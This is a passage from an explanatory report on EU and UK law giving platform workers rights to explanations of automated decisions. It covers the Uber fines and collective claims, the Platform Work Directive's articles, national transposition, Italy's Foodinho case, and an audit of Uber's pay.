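Most workers will never sue over an explanation, but they can complain to a regulator for free. In 2020, the French human rights league LDH took a collective complaint from Uber drivers, which eventually covered 171 of them, to the CNIL. The Dutch authority, the AP, handled the case because Uber has its headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024,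 for transferring their data outside the EU.

In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the AP fined Uber a further €824,990,000 for its conduct between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's systems, without any human involvement, had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber had also told drivers too little about these decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has since ended the violations.

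Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The dispute over permanent deactivation is factual, and the appeal court can resolve it from Uber's records. The figure of 126 is a weaker argument, because it covers only one year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The figure is still relevant to whether the size of the fine is fair, since the AP based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover. If the fine stands, it will be the second-largest under the GDPR, but none of the money will go to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers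 obtain their data, is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

### The 2026 claim over pay and trips

In September 2026, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange filed a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam. It covers anyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. That is about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

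The earlier cases sought explanations of Uber's decisions on pay and trips, but the foundation Stichting WIE International is asking the court to stop those decisions. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, argues that Uber sets pay and assigns trips without human involvement and that none of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. It also accuses Uber of training its algorithms on drivers' data without a legal basis, and of sending data to the United States without adequate safeguards from August 2021 to November 2023. The foundation also wants compensation and the destruction of the data Uber used for these systems.

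Its estimates of lost income come from Oxera, an economics consultancy it hired. Oxera found that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in its data earned less per hour under variable pay, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK, 66.7 per cent lost an average of £5,337. These averages cover only the drivers who lost income. Across all drivers in the data, the average loss is at most about €3,600 in the Netherlands and £3,560 in the UK, and smaller if some drivers gained. The data came from drivers' access requests, and drivers who felt underpaid may have been more likely to make one.

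Uber denies personalising pay. It says fares depend on real-time information about the trip, that it does not use a driver's history of accepting or refusing trips to set an offer, and that drivers see the pay before they accept. The claimants point out that drivers have received different offers for the same job. Something other than personalisation could explain this, such as a change in demand between two offers, so the court would need Uber's records to determine why the offers differed.

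Uber may lose even if it is right about personalisation. The 2023 appeal ruling treated pricing as a significant automated decision because it affects drivers' income. Uber would then need an exception, most likely that automated pricing is necessary for its contracts with drivers. The foundation can dispute that necessity by pointing to how Uber used to pay. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports the foundation's claim that Uber paid fixed rates for time and distance until 2020.

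### Changes in the UK and proposals in the EU

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone without relying on contract, consent or a specific law, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which is close to the test the Amsterdam appeal court applied.

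A British courier therefore keeps most of the rights to question a decision but has largely lost the right not to be subject to one. The Act also requires organisations to make only reasonable and proportionate searches for data. British courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling but need not follow it. The UK drivers in the new collective claim are relying on the EU GDPR instead, because Uber's European company is in Amsterdam.

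The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The draft would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. That would weaken the argument that automated pricing is unnecessary because Uber previously used fixed rates.

Another proposed change would let organisations refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber and Ola raised a similar objection unsuccessfully in 2021. The drivers' data supplied the evidence for the Oxera estimates and for an independent audit of Uber's pay. If courts interpret abuse broadly, workers could find it harder to gather such evidence.

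### Adding a person to the decision

A company can avoid having to explain its software under Article 22 by giving a person a real part in the decision. The Amsterdam cases show that having an employee approve what the software suggests is not enough. Under European guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Uber described a similar review by its risk team in 2021 and 2023, but won only in 2021, because the drivers had not challenged the description. Workers cannot see what a reviewer does, so the rule protects them only if courts make the company prove that the reviewer had a real part in the decision, as the appeal court did.

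The driver whom Uber interviewed had a chance to correct any mistake before losing the account. But an employee who hears the driver's side may still rely heavily on a fraud score that neither of them understands. The driver can obtain the score through an access request, but not the logic behind it.

Platforms can't use human review to avoid explaining most dispatch decisions, because a program that matches a whole city's orders every 30 seconds leaves no time for anyone to check each match. A haulage company with 50 trucks, however, could easily have a dispatcher approve every load. Long-haul drivers are therefore more likely than couriers to lose the right to an explanation, even if the dispatcher nearly always accepts the program's first choice.

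An earlier CJEU ruling, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, may limit the problem. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under this ruling, producing a score can be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. If the agency relies heavily on the warehouse's work rate when it cuts a shift, the agency picker could argue that the warehouse made the decision by calculating the rate. It is less clear whether this reasoning applies when one company both calculates the score and employs the manager, as in the driver's case.

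Metikoš would prefer that people get an explanation whenever software plays a crucial part in a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. The GDPR's wording leaves room for this, since it requires information about the logic "at least" in Article 22 cases, and Austria's data protection authority read it that way in 2020. The EU's AI Act has since added a right to an explanation of some decisions that people make using high-risk systems, but *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) finds that this right, too, leaves many legal questions open. For platform workers, the Platform Work Directive goes further and also covers decisions that software only supports.

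## The Platform Work Directive and the workers outside it

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems. A courier can therefore ask for an explanation even if a manager made the final choice after looking at a score. The GDPR often doesn't require an explanation in that case.

The Directive's rules on notices, explanations and human decisions protect self-employed couriers as well as employees. These rules apply to systems that help decide matters such as who gets an assignment, what it pays and whether an account stays open. Other rights, including those on safety, belong only to employees, whom the Directive calls "platform workers".

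### From the first notice to a request for review

Article 9 requires the platform to give each courier a written notice by the first working day. The notice lists the automated systems that affect the courier, the kinds of data they use, and the main parameters behind their decisions, with the relative importance of each. It also gives the platform's grounds for closing an account or refusing payment. The platform must inform couriers again before making changes that affect their working conditions, and must give a more detailed version to anyone who asks.

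Article 10 requires the platform to have enough trained staff to oversee the system while it is running. They must have the authority to override its decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing their job. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions have affected workers, and involve the workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform has to act, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. Only a human may restrict, suspend or close an account, which rules out the automatic suspensions for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber.

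After a decision, Article 11 entitles the courier to an oral or written explanation without undue delay, and to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss it. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The courier can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it cannot, offer compensation.

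### Lost shifts and a closed account

Suppose a platform gives each courier a booking score. The share of deliveries made on time counts for two-thirds of it, and the share of booked hours completed counts for one-third. A courier with 91 per cent on the first measure and 97 per cent on the second scores

$$\frac{2 \times 91 + 97}{3} = 93.$$

Couriers who score at least 95 can book shifts from 11:00. A courier with a lower score has to wait until 15:00, when the Friday shifts are already taken. A month later, the software flags that courier for twice marking an order as delivered while some distance from the customer's address, and a manager closes the account. The table shows what the platform would have to tell the courier.

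| | Lost Friday shift | Closed account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice by the first working day | On-time deliveries count for two-thirds of the booking score and completed hours for one-third | We may close an account if a courier marks orders as delivered away from the customer's address |
| Explanation of the decision | You scored 93 and needed 95 to book at 11:00. Other couriers had taken all 30 places by 11:20 | On 3 and 9 March, your phone was 600 metres from the address when you marked the order as delivered. Our software flagged this, and a manager decided to close your account |
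| When the explanation is due | Without undue delay after the courier asks | In writing, by the day the account closes |
| Reply to a request for review | The restaurant caused three of your late deliveries. Your corrected score is 95 | Our map had the wrong location for the building. We are reopening your account |

With 100 deliveries on record, counting those three as on time raises the first measure to 94 per cent and the score to exactly 95. Next week the courier can book early, but they have already lost last Friday's shift, which was worth €52 if it was four hours at €13 an hour.

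It is less clear whether the platform owes the courier that €52. Article 11 requires correction or compensation only when a decision infringes the worker's rights, and an unfair score alone may not infringe them. The courier could rely on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. A courier who lost the shift because of a harsh but accurately applied rule would have a weaker claim.

The courier might also have to ask for the reasons. The platform must give written reasons without being asked when a decision affects "essential aspects" of its relationship with the courier. Losing one Friday probably does not qualify, but months of late booking might, because they could deprive the courier of most of the available work.

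The deadline for correcting a wrongful decision can also pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. If the platform closes a courier's account on 10 March and the courier requests a review on 19 March, the reply is due by 2 April. But the two weeks for correcting the decision run from the decision itself, so they end on 24 March. National laws could fix this by requiring the correction no later than the reply. Article 11 does not require the platform to keep the account open in the meantime, and a courier who earns €500 a week would have lost more than €1,500 by 2 April.

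### Safety, consultation and enforcement

Article 12 requires platforms to assess whether their systems could cause accidents, stress or physical strain, and to take preventive measures. It also forbids them to use the systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. A delivery deadline that couriers can meet only by running red lights would be an obvious case. But the safety rules cover only employees, as Lai (2025) points out in *Brevi note sul lavoro tramite piattaforme digitali*. A self-employed courier can ask for an explanation of the same deadline but cannot rely on Article 12 to have it changed.

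Article 13 extends existing consultation rules to decisions that would introduce or substantially change automated systems. Workers' representatives may bring in an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. The threshold probably counts only employees, so a platform with 5,000 self-employed couriers and 100 employees might not have to pay. Representatives of self-employed couriers can see the detailed notices and request reviews, but the Directive does not entitle them to an expert.

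Employment status therefore still matters. Article 5 makes it easier to establish by presuming an employment relationship where the facts indicate direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. In Estonia's draft law, such facts included a platform assigning tasks, supervising workers or imposing sanctions, according to ERR's *Bolt*.

If the platform breaks the rules, workers can seek compensation even after their contracts have ended, and unions can act on their behalf. Courts can order a platform to disclose confidential evidence, such as the calculation behind a score, under suitable protection. Workers also have protection against retaliation. If a courier loses an account soon after complaining and can show facts that suggest a link, the platform must usually prove that it had another reason.

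Data protection authorities enforce the data protection side of Articles 7 to 11 of the directive and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Member states set the other penalties.

### What platforms can still leave out

Articles 9 to 11 require explanations to be intelligible and in plain language, but include no test of whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose the program in the example also hid some shifts from couriers it predicted would cancel. "You scored 93 and needed 95" would still be clear and true, but it would omit part of the reason. The contact person must be able to clarify the "reasons having led to the decision", which implies the real reasons. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, the CJEU required an account of the procedure "actually applied", and a court could interpret Article 11 the same way. Even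 then, someone would have to compare the explanation with the program's records, and the two-yearly evaluation does not clearly require that.

Article 9's phrase "main parameters" is vague as well. A platform could list distance, punctuality and vehicle type in order of importance without giving weights or thresholds. At Meituan, the weights change during the day, so even a list with exact weights would be out of date within hours. A list of facts about one courier would also omit the positions of other couriers, which often decide who gets an order. The notice would be more useful with typical ranges and a worked example, and national regulators could ask for both.

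Platforms would probably have to explain few of their dispatch decisions, because couriers have to ask for most explanations and seldom know about the orders they did not get. A courier can ask about a missing shift or a week of low pay, but would have to guess that a particular order existed before asking who got it. This weakens the objection a platform could raise that it makes far too many dispatch decisions to explain them all.

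Article 10 also requires that a person make the decision to close an account, but it does not state how much that person must investigate. The staff who oversee the system under Article 10 and the contact person under Article 11 must have competence and authority, but neither article expressly requires this of the manager who makes the decision. A manager who approves a fraud flag after ten seconds might appear to comply. The Amsterdam appeal court rejected such reviews under the GDPR, and workers will probably need courts to take the same view under the Directive.

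Article 11 does not cover self-employed workers who are "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, meaning traders who use a platform to offer goods or services to consumers. A plumber who finds customers through an app may fit this definition. A courier fits it less easily, since the platform usually sets the delivery fee and the customer does not choose the courier. A platform could still argue that its couriers are traders and refuse a review on that basis. The 2019 regulation entitles business users to written reasons for a suspension and usually 30 days' notice of termination, but it has no equivalent of Article 11's two-week deadline for a reply.

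### Couriers who work for subcontractors

Many couriers have a contract with a subcontractor, a smaller company that supplies riders to the platform. The platform's software may assign orders and record lateness, while the subcontractor pays wages and decides on dismissal. A dismissed courier who asks the subcontractor for reasons may hear only that the platform reported poor performance. If the courier then asks the platform, it may reply that it did not dismiss anyone. Uber's couriers in the Netherlands, who work for staffing agencies, could face the same problem.

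Article 3 requires member states to give these workers the same protection as those with a direct contract. It suggests joint and several liability, which lets a worker claim the full debt from either company. If a subcontractor went bankrupt owing a courier €900, the platform would have to pay. But the Directive requires such liability only "where appropriate", and liability for money does not settle which company must explain the dismissal. The simplest solution would be for the platform to explain what its software recorded and for the subcontractor to explain how it used the record.

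In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, has passed a resolution calling for food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly, but the resolution does not bind the government (Angene 2026, *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*). Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted labour in the sector. A ban would make one company responsible for both the software and the contract, although that company could still give poor explanations. In Italy, the union confederation CGIL (2026) complained that an April decree on platform work contained nothing on intermediaries. The Commission must pay particular attention to intermediaries when it reviews the Directive by December 2029.

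### The platforms' objections

Wolt (2026) sent the Estonian government its comments on the draft law in March. *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*, published by the Estonian trade union confederation EAKL, reports that the company wanted the presumption of employment to apply only where the platform manages and controls the work as defined in Estonian employment law. This would give platforms more certainty, because a few signs of control would not be enough to trigger it. But it would defeat much of the purpose of a presumption, since couriers would have to prove most of their case before it could help them.

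Wolt also opposed the draft's limits on personal data. The limits stop automated monitoring systems from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data while workers are not working or offering to work. A platform might want location data from just before a courier logs in, for example to investigate a shared account. Estonia could do little to meet Wolt's objection, because Article 7 of the Directive sets the same limits.

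Once the text was nearly settled, the platforms seemed less worried. *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026), in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reports that Bolt and Wolt expected no serious changes. According to ERR, the ministry largely agreed, since workers would have to want employment contracts and then win their cases one at a time. This suggests that in Estonia the rights to explanation and review, which do not depend on winning such a case, may affect more couriers than the presumption of employment.

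Savickas (2026), in *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?*, describes how Lithuania's government was divided in June over whether a person or a program should set the price of a ride or delivery. The Directive lets software set prices, but workers must be able to learn the main parameters and ask for an explanation. A platform could hardly have a person approve every fee while the customer waits, but it could have someone approve the formula, which would also give couriers a person to question about it.

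### Which countries met the deadline

The news site EUobserver reported on 3 December 2026 that only four member states had met the previous day's deadline to implement the Platform Work Directive (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive.

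On 1 December, Lithuania's parliament voted 93 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for legal changes implementing the Directive, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. The Directive required national laws to be in force by 2 December, but the Lithuanian changes apply only from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*. One committee chair said that the country was going slightly beyond the minimum. Workers will be able to demand an explanation of any automated decision and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within a set time, as Angeloska (2026) explains for the governing Social Democrats in *Skaitmeninių platformų darbuotojams*.

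Estonia's law requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest them, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). The draft required humans to make significant decisions about accounts and banned software that reads emotions from workers' faces or voices. Teraz.sk's *Podmienky práce pre digitálne platformy sa sprísnia* (2026) reports that Slovakia's parliament approved stricter conditions for platforms in September.

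In April, Italy issued a decree that extended existing protections for delivery riders and added a presumption of employment and rules on algorithmic transparency, but Eurofound's *Italian Decree-Law No. 62 of 30 April 2026 on Fair Wages* (2026) concluded that it did not implement the whole Directive. A broader draft in July covered employees, self-employed workers and certain collaborators, and the government expected it to take effect on 2 December, according to Pala's *Italy publishes draft legislation implementing the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The text that the Italian government (2026) sent to parliament listed human supervision and responsibility in algorithmic management among its aims.

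Elsewhere, couriers may wait months or longer. Finland's government submitted a bill on 5 November, according to Tiedonantaja's *PAM tiukkana esityksestä alustatyölaiksi* (2026). An earlier draft applied the presumption of employment only in proceedings before public authorities, and two union confederations told Demokraatti that it gave workers too little protection (*Wolttikuskien oikeusturvaa parantava laki lausunnoille*, 2026). Poland had a draft by early November, according to Kowalik's *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries without a published draft on 1 December, including Germany and Denmark, and France's labour minister had said the country would be late.

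The Commission urged governments on deadline day to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reports. Its usual next step is a letter of formal notice. In September, it gave governments that had missed deadlines for other directives two months to answer such letters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Fines come much later, if at all. Simet and Bacciarelli give the example of Spain, which the CJEU fined €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day for its delay over a directive on work-life balance. The daily fine adds up to about €7.2 million a year, which gives a government some reason to hurry, but it doesn't help a courier whose account closes this month.

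### Claims where national law is missing

Suppose a private platform in Germany closes a courier's account on 10 December and gives no reasons. The deadline for transposing the Directive has passed, but the courier still can't sue the platform under Article 11. The CJEU has long held, notably in *Faccini Dori* (1994), that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. After the deadline, people can enforce sufficiently clear provisions against the state, but few couriers work for public bodies.

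Under the CJEU's *Marleasing* judgment of 1990, national courts must still interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as they can. If German contract law requires a platform to act fairly when it ends a contract, the courier could argue that fairness now includes written reasons. A court cannot use this method to contradict national law or invent a procedure that has no basis in national law.

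The courier could also claim compensation from the state for failing to implement the Directive, under the principle established in *Francovich* (1991). Proving the loss would be difficult, because the courier would have to show that written reasons or a review would probably have saved the account, and the platform may hold the only evidence.

A subject access request under the GDPR is quicker, and the courier can combine it with a demand for human intervention if the decision was solely automated. Some countries have older laws that help, such as Spain's rules on algorithms and the rights of German works councils. Under Article 5, the presumption of employment applies to existing contracts only from 2 December 2026, so even after that date it will not help couriers claim employee status for earlier years.

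### The truck driver and the warehouse picker

The Directive applies only to digital labour platforms. To qualify as one, a company must provide a service at a recipient's request, at least partly at a distance by electronic means. Organising people's paid work must be an essential part of that service, and the company must use automated systems to monitor workers or help make decisions about them.

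| Test | Food delivery app | Haulage company | Online retailer's warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic service at a distance | Yes | Only if customers book through a website or similar system | Yes, for the shop as a whole |
| At a recipient's request | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because shoppers request goods rather than picking |
| Organising paid work is essential | Yes | Probably | Open to argument |
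| Automated monitoring or decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A haulage company that agrees contracts in person and takes orders by phone would fail the first test, even if software assigned every load. A company whose customers book trucks through an app comes close to meeting all four tests, though courts might still hold that the Directive was not meant for an ordinary haulage business with a booking page. Two drivers dispatched by the same program could therefore have different rights because their employers' customers place orders differently, which has no bearing on whether either driver needs an explanation.

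The Directive probably does not cover decisions about the picker that are based on the warehouse's scanner. But if the staffing agency fills shifts through an app that ranks pickers for client warehouses, the agency may be a platform. The picker could then ask the agency why a Thursday shift went to someone else. If the reason were the picker's low work rate, the agency would have to explain how it used the rate, but the Directive might not give the picker a right to ask the warehouse how it calculated the rate.

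*A window of opportunity at risk* describes the Directive as a chance for governments to improve conditions for platform workers beyond its minimum standards. Member states may also extend its protections to conventional employees, but according to Angene, Germany's government currently plans no extension beyond platform work.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help the driver and the picker because it also covers people who do not work through a platform. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. As with the Directive, the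 right still applies when a manager makes the final choice.

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI for dismissing or promoting workers, for monitoring and evaluating their performance, and for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A dispatch program that uses only a truck's location, the deadline and the driver's legal hours would probably fall outside the last category. If it also used a model that predicted lateness from each driver's past trips, it would be much more likely to qualify.

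The Act does not treat the picker's warehouse software as AI, because the software only does simple arithmetic under a rule that people wrote. It divides scans by hours worked and flags anyone below 90 per cent of the median. The picker would have a better claim if the warehouse used machine learning to predict who would fall behind, even though the picker could lose just as many shifts under the simple threshold.

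Neither worker can count on the right yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for systems used in employment is 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so employers have a strong argument for refusing requests until then.

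### A global treaty and proposals for all workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted its first convention on platform work in June 2026. Drafts included duties to inform workers about automated systems and to provide human review of some decisions. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify the convention as a global minimum. It binds only the countries that ratify it, which must then apply it through their own laws or collective agreements. It could matter most to couriers in countries with nothing like the Directive. A truck driver or picker in a standard employment relationship would gain little from it, because it covers platform work.

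In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for workers in general. The Parliament wanted workers to receive information about the systems, and humans to oversee the systems and make decisions such as dismissals. In the same month, the Commission began consulting unions and employers' organisations on a planned Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the subjects. Employers' organisations argue that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing employment law already cover the matter.

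The driver's case is a good test of that argument. The GDPR may not require an explanation of the program's logic if a dispatcher approves each load, and Article 86 may not require one if the program considers only locations and hours. The driver could still obtain a copy of the data, and could bring a claim if the company broke working-time or safety law, but neither would reveal why the program keeps sending the same driver to the slowest dock. A general law could give every employee Article 11's right to an explanation of decisions that software supports. Directives usually give member states about two years to pass national laws, so even a quick agreement would probably not help the driver before 2029.

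## Whether the explanations given match the decision process

A company can give couriers every explanation the Platform Work Directive requires and still misdescribe how its software makes decisions. There are four main ways to check an explanation against other evidence.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting an app's traffic | What data the phone sends and receives, when, and to whom | What the company's servers do with the data |
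| Pooling subject access requests | Patterns in the company's own records across many workers | Data the company left out, and workers who did not take part |
| Comparing outcomes with the stated rule | Results the rule cannot account for | Which unstated factor produced them |
| Inspection by a regulator | Databases, settings and internal messages | Anything inspectors do not know to ask for |

Suppose a platform tells couriers that anyone who scores at least 95 can book shifts from 11:00. If ten couriers with scores of 96 have to wait until 15:00, the stated rule is wrong or incomplete. But even if every result fits the rule, the program may be using a different one. For example, if couriers who refuse many orders also tend to have low scores, ranking couriers by refusals would produce nearly the same list. To tell the two rules apart, a tester would need results for couriers who score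 well but often refuse orders.

### The hidden score at Foodinho

Agosti, Bronowicka and colleagues studied the rider app of Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, over about three years for *Exercising workers rights in algorithmic management systems* (2023). According to *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, they posed as a courier, ran the app on a modified version of Android that exposed the app's hidden behaviour, and analysed the data it sent.

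The researchers reported that the app tracked riders' location outside working hours and shared it with companies that its documentation did not name. They also found a hidden score that did not match the "Excellence Score", which riders could look up and which determined how early they could book shifts. Glovo declined to comment when AlgorithmWatch asked about the hidden score. The researchers could see the score in the app's data but could not tell whether any decision depended on it.

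Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was able to look inside Foodinho's systems. It had already inspected the company twice when it received a report about the app and returned in July 2023. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), company representatives first told inspectors they did not know what the rating meant, then said it fed into the Excellence Score, and finally said it was left over from an older version of the app.

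The inspectors found that, since 2021, the system had sent the app a fixed rating of 4.5 for every rider. They also found a separate table that held a value between 0 and 1, calculated from customers' feedback, for a business model that Foodinho did not use in Italy.

Nobody has shown that the hidden score affected assignments. The fixed 4.5 rating could not have, because every rider had the same one. The values between 0 and 1 could differ between riders, and the evidence that Foodinho did not use them is largely the company's own account, which the Garante accepted. The Garante still found that Foodinho had broken data protection law by keeping inaccurate and unnecessary data about riders. The company removed the fixed rating in January 2024.

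The finding about location is much stronger because it concerns data leaving the phone, which researchers can observe directly. Foodinho had told riders that it received their location only while they were making deliveries. The regulator established that tracking continued when the app was in the background and, until 22 August 2023, even when the rider had not opened it. Foodinho replied that a Google Maps component collected positions on its own schedule, and said it did not use the off-shift data its systems received.

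The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million. EDRi credits the outside researchers with uncovering the off-shift tracking and the data sharing, but the decision also covered automated decisions, misleading notices and facial recognition. Foodinho must show an icon when location tracking is active and switch tracking off when the app is in the background, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the deadline for meeting the regulator's requirements later rose from 60 days to 150. An earlier €2.6 million fine, from 2021, became final after Foodinho failed to resume its court challenge.

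### What Foodinho told riders about decisions

Foodinho's privacy notice also told riders that the company created no profiles of them and made no automated decisions. The Garante found that the company did both through its Excellence Score. In Florence, orders delivered over 28 days counted for 45 per cent of the score, customers' ratings for 33, work in busy periods for 17 and missed shifts for 5. Other cities had different weights.

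The software also rescaled each measure against all the riders in the city:

$$\text{rescaled value} = 5 \times \frac{\text{own value} - \text{lowest value}}{\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value}}$$

If values in the city run from 4 to 5, a rider with 4.5 gets 2.5. If the lowest value then falls to 3, the same rider gets 3.75 without doing anything differently. An explanation that covered only the rider's own deliveries and ratings would not account for the change. The company argued that riders freely chose when to work, but its booking data showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan were full every day.

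In October 2022, two days after a rider's fatal road accident in Florence, Foodinho's system sent the rider a message saying that the account was closed "for failure to comply with Terms and Conditions". An employee had in fact closed it to stop anyone else using it. Foodinho blamed human error, but the regulator found that the software sent the same text whenever an account's status changed, whatever the reason. A manager's internal message, "do as with the others", suggested that this had happened before.

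The stock text also misled living riders. When Foodinho suspected fraud, it suspended the account and emailed the rider, who had six days to respond. The automatic message made the suspension sound final and did not mention any way to reverse it. A rider who believed the message might not have replied, and could have lost the account as a result.

Foodinho told the regulator that staff checked deactivations by hand. It agreed that software imposed temporary blocks automatically, for example when a document expired. In 2022 there were 53,861 blocks and, by the inspectors' count, 6,369 deactivations, or about 17 deactivations a day. An expert report commissioned by the company counted 3,768 deactivations between March and 20 December, about 13 a day.

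The Garante argued that the company had produced no evidence that the checks made a meaningful difference to the decision. This is a better argument that the reviews were a formality than the number of cases alone, since seventeen a day is not an impossible workload for a team. Some grounds also left a reviewer little to assess, such as two shifts on different days booked less than a second apart. Like the Amsterdam appeal court in Uber's case, the regulator expected the company to prove that its human review was real.

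### Uber's average and the single trip

Uber used to take a fixed commission from its UK drivers, 20 per cent of the fare and later 25. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues compared the stated rate with drivers' records from before February 2022 and found that the commission Uber took always matched it.

Uber ended its fixed commission in London in early 2023, when it introduced dynamic pricing. It now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing drivers the fares and barred them from asking passengers what they paid. Since around the end of 2024, it has told drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

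The Oxford researchers worked with the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, which obtained 258 drivers' records through subject access requests. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A response typically contained 40 to 45 files with nothing to link a payment to a trip, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. For the year before dynamic pricing, the fare field no longer appeared to show what the passenger had paid, so the audit has no figures for Uber's share in that year.

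After the change, Uber's mean share was still 25 per cent, but its median share, the middle value, was 29 per cent. On some trips it kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. For example, if Uber's shares on five trips were −5, 25, 29, 36 and 40 per cent, the mean would be 25 per cent and the median 29 per cent.

According to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025), Uber's commission rose from around 25 per cent to 29 per cent. That compares the old fixed rate with the new median and leaves out the mean, which did not change. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber replied that it did not recognise the figures and that its average share over the week had been stable for several years. The audit's mean supports Uber's claim about its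 average share.

Uber's mean share per fare can stay stable while its share of the total money changes. The researchers found that Uber tended to take a larger share of higher fares. If it keeps 10 per cent of an £8 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25 per cent, but it has kept £16.80 of £48, or 35 per cent of the money.

Uber also calculates its share differently from the audit. If a £20 trip carries a £3 discount for the passenger and the driver receives £14, Uber's cut is £6 by the audit's method and £3 by Uber's, which subtracts the discount. Either method can be reasonable, but a driver needs to know which one Uber used.

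Even a correct weekly average cannot explain the pay for a single trip. One driver told the researchers that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. That driver could not learn from an average of 25 per cent why Uber had kept half. Drivers who see the pay before accepting can better decide whether to take a trip, but they still can't see how Uber divided the fare.

Hourly pay raises a similar problem. Uber defines working time as only the time a driver spends driving to a passenger and carrying them. By that definition, drivers in the audit averaged £29.46 an hour before costs between 2020 and 2024. The average was £15.98 with time spent waiting for trips included.

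Binns and colleagues also concluded that pay had become less predictable. They trained models to predict pay from more than 60 details of each trip, such as distance and time of day, then tested the models on trips from another year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 for 2024, so pay under the new system still followed a pattern.

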